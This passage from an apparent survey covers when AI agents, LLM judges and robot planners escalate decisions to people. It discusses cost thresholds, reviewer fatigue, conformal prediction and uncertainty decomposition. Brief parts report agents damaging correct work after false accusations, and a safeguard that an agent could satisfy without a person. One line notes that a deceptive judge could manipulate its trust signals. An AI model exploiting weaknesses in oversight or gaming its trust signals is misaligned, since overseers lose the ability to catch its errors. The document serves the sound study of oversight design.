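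### Telling the model what an error costs

The obvious remedy is to put the cost ratio in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the model that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and varied how much it reasoned before answering. They counted a decision as correct if it followed the 75% rule, given the predictive accuracy for that kind of case.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
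|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost ratio stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes, while either one helped GPT-5-mini. These percentages treat all mistakes alike, so they don't measure money saved. Where the alternative costs 1 unit, acting costs 1.04 units at 74% accuracy and 2 units at 50%, but each counts as one wrong decision.

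They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. The examples covered three of the four datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. After training, the model made the right choice about 100% of the time, including on film ratings, the dataset left out of training.

Without the hints, the score dropped to about 84% on the two datasets tested this way (hotel bookings and loans). The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it supplied its own accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This does little harm at a ratio of 2 or 50, where the threshold is 50% or 98% and a rough guess falls on the correct side. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so almost any guess in that range leads the model to act. Only 48–68% of its decisions were correct at that ratio,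 and always making the same choice could do about as well. The 84% doesn't show this failure because it is an average over all six ratios.

So the training taught the model to do a multiplication but didn't make it better at knowing when it was likely to be wrong. In real use, no decision tree supplies the accuracy for each case. Somebody has to estimate it from similar cases with known answers, which is one reason an operator's labels could be worth keeping. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion about small models that hand work over to larger ones. He proves that the extra cost of a badly timed handover has a bound that depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimated chance of success is, and argues that improving this estimate matters more than improving the decision rule. The robot planner KnowNo instead uses labelled cases to decide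 which options remain plausible, and asks when there is more than one.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

In this experiment the human is right by definition, because the recorded decision is used as the correct answer. Chow's rule, the classical threshold for declining to answer, makes the same assumption. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that the rule covers the special case in which whoever takes over is always right.

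Real reviewers make mistakes, and the formula can take this into account. If the reviewer is wrong at rate $e$, and those errors cost as much as the agent's, escalating costs $c_\ell + e\,c_w$. The agent should then escalate when

$$p < 1-e-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

The threshold falls by exactly $e$. With a cost ratio of 4 and a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, it drops from 75% to 65%. At 70% confidence, the expected cost of acting is still 1.2, but the expected cost of asking is now 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.4, so the agent should act. Shaikh derives the same threshold for the case where the small model has finished its answer and can turn to a stronger model for help. The algebra is the same whether the helper is a model or a person.

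An agent that is overconfident by 10 points also acts from 65% upwards. If its reviewer errs 10% of the time, the two problems cancel out and the agent asks at the right point by accident. Fixing the agent's calibration without checking the reviewer's error rate would then make it ask too often.

The threshold should use the reviewer's error rate on the cases that reach the reviewer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) therefore compares the model's chance of being right with the reviewer's chance on the same kind of case at the same time. A reviewer might be right about 95% of familiar sign-up forms but only 70% of obscure ones. At a cost ratio of 4, the threshold would be 70% for the familiar forms and 45% for the obscure ones. Doubtful cases are often hard for people too, so a reviewer's overall error rate will probably make asking look better than it is. One way to measure the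 rate, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, is to mix known bad outputs into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

A reviewer's error rate can also depend on how often the system asks, because people who approve many requests may stop reading them closely. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) tests for overload by multiplying the number of items by the time each one needs and checking that the result doesn't exceed the reviewers' available time. Three hundred actions a day at two minutes each take ten hours to review. A reviewer with four hours can check 40% of them properly, but would have to rush to check them all.

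*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how overloading a reviewer affects safety. An LLM scored the risk of 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the system escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The lowest share was 42%, when the system escalated 64% of all actions. By the 35th review, the simulated reviewer was wrong 20% of the time, which would lower the threshold to 55% at a cost ratio of 4.

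Turan built the fatigue into the model, so, as he acknowledges, the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a more elaborate method that learns when to defer to a tiring expert, but its tests also use simulated people. Both still show that a threshold tuned for a fresh reviewer can be wrong once that reviewer tires.

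### Fixed rules for actions that can't be undone

For an irreversible action, the cost of an error can be so high that the formula stops being practical. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%. Showing that an agent is that reliable, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 3,000 labelled cases without an error, and few developers have that many for a database deletion. The agent's confidence is also not enough on its own to decide when to escalate. Lin and colleagues point out that two situations with the same estimated risk can call for different responses if the agent can recover from only one of them.

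The alternative is a fixed rule, like the explicit ones in AURA's memory, that always stops the agent before certain kinds of action. To write one, a developer has to sort actions by whether they can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses four classes:

- actions that change nothing, such as reading a page
- actions with an exact inverse, such as renaming a file
- actions that the agent can compensate for at some cost, such as cancelling a booking for a fee
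- actions with no remedy, such as sending an email to a stranger

Changing the tool can move an action from one class to another, which improving the model can't do. For example, if an email system holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, the agent can cancel the message during that time and so has less reason to interrupt anyone.

*POLAR* (2026) applies such a classification by checking each tool call, before it runs, against a hand-written list of what each tool does and how its effects can be undone. People can inspect the list, which is an advantage over asking an LLM for a verdict. But someone has to extend it for every new set of tools, and a wrong entry will cause the same error every time it is used.

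Stopping before destructive actions has some experimental support. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One safeguard blocked deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It cut this over-correction by about 72% across two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. However, a written instruction to look for such evidence before acting cut it by about 69% without the safeguard. The agent could also satisfy the safeguard without a person, so the experiment is better evidence for pausing than for human approval.

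Fixed rules take up reviewers' attention just as other triggers do. A reviewer who confirms forty harmless deletions a day may well confirm the next one even if it is harmful, so it makes sense to keep the list of fixed rules short and use the cost-based threshold for everything else.

### Which part of a case needs a person

So far, the choice has been to send a person the whole case or none of it. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the case into factors and ask which ones a person should judge. Their example is peer review at ICLR, a machine learning conference. An LLM scores each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a person judges only a few of them. A statistical model combines the LLM's scores with the person's judgments to predict the paper's average rating.

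Under a linear model, the value of asking about aspect $j$ is roughly

$$\beta_j^2 \times \text{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

Here $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgement that the LLM's scores can't predict, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly that part affects the final rating. If the LLM rates every paper's clarity 0.2 too high but ranks papers as people do, subtracting 0.2 fixes the problem without asking a person. If it gives nearly every paper the same score for rigour while reviewers' scores vary widely, asking a person can add a lot, provided that rigour matters to the rating.

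In a test on 3,408 papers, GPT-5-mini's scores plus human judgements on three aspects predicted the rating with an average error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten aspects without the LLM and about 0.70 for the LLM's scores alone. Asking about the aspects where the LLM and the reviewers were expected to disagree most worked clearly worse. This is a problem for any trigger based on doubt or disagreement alone, because it will ask about matters that don't affect the decision. In AURA's sign-up example, the operator's view on privacy is worth asking for only if it is hard to predict and could change what happens to the form.

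The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper (support for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed list would have done just as well here. It never chose ethics, which only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discuss. Tan and colleagues still don't consider ethics unimportant, and they recommend that whoever runs the process decide in advance which factors always go to a person, much like a fixed rule for irreversible actions. In their data, always asking a person about ethics added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

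No reviewer answered a question in this study either. An LLM extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and the ratings to be predicted came from those same reviews, which inflates the results. When Tan and colleagues took the judgements from one reviewer and the rating from the others, judgements on three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement expected from all ten, down from 94–98%. They don't claim that this saves reviewers time, since a reviewer who comments on three aspects still has to read the whole paper.

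## KnowNo: asking when several options remain plausible

A cost-based threshold works only if the agent can estimate its own chance of being right, and the models in the previous section often couldn't. KnowNo, a robot planner from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, can use poor confidence estimates. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the planner uses past cases to find out how unlikely an option must look before the robot can ignore it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the person means.

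### From a list of options to a question

An LLM writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave. KnowNo labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and KnowNo uses the probability the LLM gives each letter as its confidence in that option. Comparing whole sentences instead would favor shorter ones, because longer sentences get lower probabilities regardless of how good the plan is.

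KnowNo then needs a cutoff, which it gets from conformal prediction. This is a statistical method that keeps a set of options, called the prediction set, large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The developer collects $N$ calibration cases and marks the correct option $y_i$ in each. If $\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in that option, the case gets the score

$$\kappa_i = 1-\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

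A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence. For an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, the method sorts the scores and picks one of them, $\hat q$. The prediction set contains every option whose confidence is at least $1-\hat q$:

$$\hat q = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil\text{-th smallest score} \qquad\qquad C(x)=\{\,y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. Options with a confidence of at least 0.25 stay in the set. If the model gives three options confidences of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the first two stay and the robot asks the person to choose. If the confidences are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, only the first option stays and the robot acts on it. If no option reaches 0.25, the robot also asks for help, but it has no options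 to offer and the person stops the task.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than $\hat q$, so the right option stays in the set. This holds no matter how badly calibrated the model is.

A poor model still makes the robot ask the operator more questions. If the model often gives the right option a confidence of only 0.05, $\hat q$ rises to about 0.95, and the robot must ask whenever a second option's confidence reaches 0.05.

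For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration task by its worst step and apply the resulting cutoff at every step. A 10% error target then covers the whole task rather than each step separately.

### What 90% coverage allows

Coverage is an average over all cases, including those the robot sends to a person. Suppose the robot handles 100 cases and decides 50 alone. With 90% coverage, the right option is missing from about 10 prediction sets. All 10 could be among the 50 the robot decided alone, so its error rate on those could reach 20%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of case separately, so the robot could be right about nearly every bowl and wrong about a third of the cleaning products.

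The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true coverage will be between about 85% and 94% nine times out of ten, depending on which cases the developer collected. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a stricter cutoff to account for this. By their formula, a developer who wants to be 99% sure that the error rate stays below 15% has to calibrate for an error rate of about 11%. Labelling 400 examples took them about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

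The guarantee for the finished task also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation.

### How much help the robots needed

Ren and colleagues mainly compared KnowNo with a rule called Simple Set, which uses the same confidences. It adds options in order of confidence, highest first, until their total exceeds the target success rate. At a 90% target, with confidences of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, it keeps the first two options because 0.80 alone is not enough. Simple Set would therefore ask a question, whereas KnowNo, with its cutoff of 0.25, would act.

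In a simulation, a robot arm followed vague instructions for moving blocks and bowls, such as a request for "a few blocks". KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% success target. When the instructions were most ambiguous, it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Asking the model whether it was certain worked well at some success rates, but gave the user no way to choose the rate. Running 20 versions of the prompt and counting the answers took 20 times as much computing and sometimes failed to produce the right option.

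Ren and colleagues also compared KnowNo with Simple Set in two experiments on real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, over 50 trials for each method. In the other, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues loosened Simple Set until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's in simulation, which makes the amounts of help comparable:

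| Experiment and method | Plan correct | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (75% target), KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (85% target), KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced the rate of human help by 14 percentage points in both experiments, but the robots were still far from independent. In the food-sorting experiment, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, short of the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and a robot can still fail to carry out a correct one.

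When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen planner's model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, 87% of the plans were still correct, but the share of cases in which the planner asked a question rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. Conformal prediction did not remove this bias but compensated for it by making the planner ask more often.

### What a choice from a list can teach

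The operator answers KnowNo by picking from the options that remain. If option E is among them and is correct, the operator can describe an action the robot didn't list. Otherwise the operator makes a single choice without giving a reason.

A person may pick the plastic bowl because metal would damage the microwave, or because they want to keep the metal bowl for salad. Only the first reason would also apply to a metal tray tomorrow. A system that stored only the choice could not determine which reason applied. KnowNo has no step for storing answers, and Ren and colleagues leave open-ended questions about preferences to future work.

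The person's choice gives an evaluator a correct label to compare with the model's confidences. These labels come only from cases in which the robot asked, so adding them to the calibration set could make the cutoff too strict or too lenient. They leave out the easy cases, as well as confident mistakes where a single wrong option remained and nobody noticed.

### Asking a second model first

Later planners try to settle some questions without asking a person. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) gives each robot in a team its own prediction set. If a robot's set contains several options, the robots choose their actions again in a different order. They call the operator only if a fixed number of these attempts fail.

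*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second LLM. The system translates robot instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "pick up the bottle but never enter the living room". It builds each formula piece by piece. For each piece, it queries GPT-4o ten times and uses the frequency of each answer as the confidence, so it doesn't need the model's internal probabilities.

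If more than one answer remains, the system gives DeepSeek v3 the same question and keeps only the answers in both models' prediction sets. For example, if GPT-4o's set contains "pick up the box" and "go to storage", and DeepSeek's contains "pick up the box" and "put it down", the system continues with "pick up the box" without asking the user. The guarantee still holds because the calibration score uses the lowest confidence that either model assigned to the right answer at any step. A cutoff based on that score keeps the right answer in both sets often enough to meet the guarantee.

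With a 99% target, the second model reduced the share of tasks that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The success rate was 99.2% with the second model and 98.2% without it. Each figure comes from ten rounds of 20 test tasks, so the difference in success is too small to mean much. The drop in requests for help is large.

Many of the models' mistakes were misplaced parentheses, which a second competent model can often catch. It is less clear that a second model can help when the instruction is ambiguous. One of the test instructions has two reasonable translations, and Sundarsingh and colleagues counted only the one they intended as correct. Two models could agree on the usual meaning of a sentence and still be wrong about what a particular user wants. Each question that a second model settles also leaves the system with one fewer human answer to learn from.

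### When the cases or the evaluator change

The ranking argument requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that no one could tell from the scores which case came last. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails by calibrating their system on delivery tasks and then giving it tasks about sending messages, talking to people and exploring.

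With a 99% target, the success rate fell to 84.5%, and with a 95% target it fell to 79.5%. The system asked the user for help in only 6% and 3.5% of these tasks, respectively. Most errors occurred because the right answer was missing from at least one model's prediction set. If only one answer remains, the system does not ask for help, even if that answer is wrong. An operator who watched only the number of questions would have had little warning that one task in five or six was failing.

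An evaluator that learns from each answer can break the condition even if the cases stay the same. Suppose the developer calibrates it in March and gets the cutoff of 0.25. By June it has stored 200 answers and gives its top option more confidence and the others less. A correct option that ranked second with 0.30 in March may now get 0.20. The March cutoff then removes it, and the evaluator acts on the wrong option without asking. Sundarsingh and colleagues warn that even changing the number of queries after calibration undermines the guarantee.

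The developer can run the updated evaluator on the old calibration cases and compute a new cutoff. This needs no new labels unless the operators' standards have changed. But the calibration cases have to stay out of the evaluator's memory. If the evaluator can look up their answers, it will give the right options very high confidence, the scores will be close to zero, and the new cutoff will be much too strict for cases it hasn't seen. Recomputing the cutoff after every answer takes a lot of computation, so a developer would more likely save up answers and update the evaluator in batches.

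### LLM judges with a limit on disagreement

KnowNo's guarantee leaves open how often the robot errs when it acts alone. For an LLM judge, that is usually the number that matters, because nobody reviews the verdicts it issues alone. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, therefore set a minimum rate of human agreement for exactly those verdicts. Their judges choose the better of two responses and keep a verdict only if their confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$. The aim is

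$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. To find $\lambda$, Jung and colleagues start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they count the disagreements among the accepted calibration cases and work out how high the true rate could plausibly be. They stop before that upper estimate exceeds $\alpha$.

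The system passes doubtful cases from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. On ChatArena, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the target was 85% agreement with people. The system judged 63.2% of cases and agreed with people on 85.8% of those, while GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 78% when it judged every case. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, the target was 90%, and the system judged 55.7% of cases. It met its target in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of each dataset, which is within the 10% chance of failure that Jung and colleagues had allowed.

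*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less demanding rule that holds on average over calibration sets. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 calibration cases. *SCOPE*'s rule permits 19 errors among them, but Jung and colleagues' rule permits only 14, because with 15 the true error rate could too easily be above 10%. A developer who calibrates once and then relies on the result for months has good reason to prefer the stricter rule.

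SCOPE also shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averages the two results, which reduces any bias toward the response shown first. With a 10% error limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three main benchmarks. The share of cases judged varied far more, from 24.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench to 98.3% for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench. With a 5% limit, Qwen2.5-7B judged only 1.8% of MT-Bench, so a person would have had to decide almost every case. Newer judges would probably judge a larger share.

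A judge can meet the error limit without being well calibrated. With SCOPE's confidence score, Qwen2.5-14B had a calibration error of 0.174 on MT-Bench but still kept its error rate at 9.8%. When the same model stated its confidence in words, its calibration error was lower, at 0.114, but the stated confidence was useless for choosing which verdicts to keep. It was higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, compared with 78% for SCOPE's score. Resolution, the ability to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, mattered more here than calibration.

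Jung and colleagues improved calibration by showing the judge examples of people's preferences. They ran each case five times with examples from different annotators and averaged the results. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039 on TL;DR, and from 0.217 to 0.095 on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot answers. Examples with random labels, which carry no real information about what people prefer, also reduced the errors, to 0.079 and 0.113. That is about three-quarters of the improvement on TL;DR and 85% on AlpacaEval. A developer who sees better calibration after adding operators' answers to a judge's prompt should also test random answers before concluding that the judge has learned from the real ones.

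Neither system sends its undecided cases to a person, although a developer could easily add that step. Reviewers may disagree about those cases, however. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each case in a sample from ChatArena. On average, 90% of the labels matched the majority label in cases the system judged, compared with 82% in cases it left undecided.

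## Dice and sentence pairs: separating a judge's ignorance from human disagreement

When Jung and colleagues' judges left a case undecided, the cause may have been disagreement among people, which one more label won't settle, or the judge's ignorance, which another label can reduce. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart using the judge's predictions and the labels a developer already has. Lail tested the method himself and works at Composo AI, a company that evaluates LLM output.

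### Adding human labels to a prediction

Most LLM judges give one verdict per case, but the judge in Lail's model predicts how a pool of experts would divide. Suppose the experts can label a sign-up form "allow", "warn" or "block". The judge might predict that 80% would choose "allow", 10% "warn" and 10% "block".

A regression then estimates how many human labels this prediction is worth. This number is the trust, $\lambda$. If $\hat q$ is the prediction, $n$ is the number of human labels for the form and $c$ counts them by class, the updated estimate $m$ is

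$$\alpha = \lambda \hat q + c \qquad\qquad m = \frac{\alpha}{\lambda+n}$$

With a trust of 5, the prediction counts as five imaginary labels: 4 for "allow", 0.5 for "warn" and 0.5 for "block". If two reviewers then choose "warn", the estimate becomes

$$m = \frac{(4,\;0.5,\;0.5)+(0,\;2,\;0)}{5+2} = (0.571,\;0.357,\;0.071)$$

With a trust of 50, the same two labels would only lower the share for "allow" from 80% to 77%.

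The regression estimates trust in the judge from features of the case: how much the judge's prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, its stated confidence, the number of labels, and how closely the case resembles others that people have labelled. It weights these features to make the existing labels as probable as possible. If the judge has predicted badly on unfamiliar forms, trust in it falls for those forms and human labels count for more.

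People's labels can change how much the system relies on the judge, but the regression never changes the judge's prediction. If the judge leans towards "allow" on every sign-up form, it will keep doing so on new ones, and the labels will correct the estimate only for the forms people have labelled.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

The usual measure of total uncertainty is entropy, written $H$. It is zero if one label is certain and highest if all labels are equally likely. Lail splits the entropy of the estimate into two parts:

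$$\underbrace{H(m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{I(y;p)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

Here $p$ is the pool's true division of opinion, which nobody observes directly, and $y$ is one further label. The disagreement term is the model's expected spread of opinion in the pool. The ignorance term is how much one more label should reveal about $p$. These terms quantify the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the opening section, respectively.

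The table applies the formula to the form above and to two others, on which reviewers choose only between "allow" and "block".

| Form | Estimate | Total | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with trust 5, no labels | 0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| The same form after two "warn" labels | 0.57 / 0.36 / 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Form A: trust 2, no labels | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
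| Form B: trust 2, 20 labels split 10–10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Forms A and B have the same total uncertainty, so a trigger based on entropy would treat them alike. But nobody has looked at form A, while 20 people have looked at form B and disagreed. By Lail's formula for the value of a label, one more label on form A would reduce expected squared error about 59 times as much as one more on form B.

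The two "warn" labels raise the total uncertainty of the other form from 0.64 to 0.88, because they make the estimate more even. They still reduce the model's ignorance. A system that kept asking until the total fell would respond to these informative answers by asking again, much like one that relied on AURA's variance.

### Five hundred dice

A researcher can check the split only where the true disagreement is known. Lail used 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases, treating each roll as a label from a randomly chosen expert. A die that nearly always lands on the same face represents experts who nearly always agree. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. Some descriptions contained no information about the bias, and others nearly revealed it.

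The two estimates measured different things. The ignorance estimate correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true disagreement. The disagreement estimate correlated at 0.45 with the true disagreement and −0.12 with the error. However, Lail had included how informative each description was as an input to the regression, and a developer with real cases wouldn't have such reliable information. Total uncertainty also tracked the error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57, because this judge predicted equal odds when it had no information.

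Stated confidence did much worse. The error in this table is the sum of the gaps between predicted and true probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2:

| Description of the die | Average error | Average stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail gives both error figures for the third row.) A system that escalated every prediction with a stated confidence below 75 would have accepted most of the predictions about dice that the judge knew nothing about, and sent most of the nearly perfect predictions to people. Overall, escalating the cases with the lowest stated confidence did no better than choosing cases at random.

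Asking the judge again in different words wouldn't have exposed the problem, because three wordings of the prompt gave almost identical predictions for the dice without information. The question about confidence may have contributed, since a judge could reasonably report high confidence that equal odds are the best guess for an unknown die. Lail tried only one prompt design, so another might produce more sensible numbers.

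Lail also showed the judge some of the rolls and let it revise its own prediction. The judge's average error was 0.258, and the formula's was 0.262. Lail describes this as a loss for the judge, but on these figures the judge did slightly better. Without the information about the descriptions, the formula's error was 0.307. So the dice results don't clearly show that a developer needs the formula to update a prediction, although the formula does provide the separate estimate of ignorance.

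### Three thousand sentence pairs

The second experiment used real human disagreement. ChaosNLI is a public set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail set aside 50 labels per pair as the answer key and revealed between 0 and 10 of the others to the model. Two random halves of the annotators differ by 0.158 on average, which is roughly the lowest error to expect. The judge's error was 0.458, even though its stated confidence averaged 90.3.

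Several rules then chose the 10% of pairs (311) that should get more labels. The table gives the total error that those labels removed:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

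Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty. But total uncertainty, the usual trigger, did no better than random here, so the gap reflects that trigger's weakness at least as much as the strength of ranking by ignorance.

The second row is the more important comparison, because a developer could get almost the same benefit by starting with the pairs that have the fewest labels. The difference of 0.7 has a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1. Lail attributes the near-tie to the trust values, which hardly varied. Each prediction was worth about five labels, so the total evidence for a pair was about 5 plus its number of human labels. Ranking by ignorance therefore mostly followed the label counts.

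This confirms that it is useful to track how much people have already said about a case, but not that the regression can find the cases a judge is ignorant about. That ability would matter most in a new system, where no case has labels yet, so counting them can't tell cases apart. A sparse-memory trigger like AURA's could work well if it counted only human answers.

The result is also somewhat exploratory, because Lail had planned to test a different rule, the expected value of one label. That rule's advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive. Ranking by ignorance did best of seven rules. Its lead grew when the budget rose to 20% of the pairs, but results for budgets below 10% were inconclusive.

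Lail's simulations suggest when the regression could help. If stated confidence was reliably backwards, the regression reversed it and kept its advantage over total uncertainty. If confidence carried no information and nothing else indicated how the quality of the predictions varied, that advantage fell from about 50 to 3.6 percentage points of the best possible gain. Adding a measure of familiarity that didn't come from the judge restored much of it.

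He acknowledges that each experiment used one judge and one prompt design, that his intervals don't apply to new items, and that a deceptive judge could manipulate the signals used to decide how much to trust it. He knows of no public dataset that has both many labels per item and real variation in how familiar the items are to a judge. He wants the comparison with "fewest labels first" on such data to be fixed before anyone sees the results.

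### Judges whose probabilities do find errors

A judge's confidence can also be estimated without asking the judge to state it. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and no text. They used the highest probability as JEV's confidence. On 4,850 benchmark items, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98% of the time when it was 1.

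This was good enough to decide which cases to send to a stronger model. With a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, JEV passed 31.5% of 1,610 new comparisons to GPT-6 Astra. Those cases contained 85% of JEV's errors. The combination was right on 93.4% of the comparisons and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%. On two harder sets of tasks, with stricter thresholds, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but JEV had to pass on 74% of cases.

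JEV's confidence was a less reliable signal when the worse answer was written more elaborately. JEV was wrong on 26 of the 151 such pairs where its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 7 of 136 when both answers had the same style. On long answers without a reference text, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence was no lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped to filter out the errors.

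A developer also needs enough labels to choose the threshold. Li and colleagues simulated this choice many times, with a limit of two percentage points on the loss against GPT-6. When they picked the most permissive threshold that met this limit on the sample, the loss on other cases exceeded the limit in 40–50% of the simulations. When they allowed for sampling error, this failure rate fell to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

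A stronger model can't correct mistakes that it also makes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared 83 confident errors by JEV with the median verdict of three stronger LLM judges, which matched JEV's wrong answer in 82 cases. This suggests sending some confident verdicts to people, since neither a confidence threshold nor a second model would catch these errors, though some of them may be errors in the labels. When a member of Li and colleagues' team checked 26 factual answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support.

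Correcting a judge's calibration doesn't necessarily make it useful for escalation. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested an open model that was close to guessing on several benchmarks. A single correction, fitted on labelled cases, cut its calibration error from as much as 0.40 to at most 0.062. To keep 97% of a stronger judge's accuracy, the system still had to escalate between 92% and 100% of cases, because the corrected confidence, though accurate, was low nearly everywhere.

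Sometimes the type of case is a better guide than confidence. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) used labelled cases to learn which judges help on which kinds of task. Their method had lower squared error than a confidence-based cascade in seven of eight comparisons, but it spent more on judges in all eight.

### Agents that grow too confident

An agent's confidence has to be useful while the agent is still working. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed in the end, and compared the answers with a predictor that used only the number of steps taken.

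On ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps, the step count ranked successful runs above failed ones far more often than the agents' own estimates did: 76% of the time versus 53% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 77% versus 29% for Llama-3.1-8B. At 29%, it would be better to trust the Llama agent more when it was less confident. On short question-answering tasks, the agents' estimates were nominally better than the step count at ranking runs but less well calibrated.

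Calibration also changed during a run, which the average error doesn't show. In one question-answering test, Qwen2.5-32B underestimated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 points at the sixth. Models were overconfident late in the run in all four combinations of model and task, including one with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The step count is a poor trigger despite its good score. It predicts failure on ALFWorld because failing agents keep going until they run out of steps, so the signal is clearest when there is little time left to act on it. The first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, each model's stated confidence in its action was about 85%, but Qwen completed the task in only 10% of these runs and Llama in 8%.

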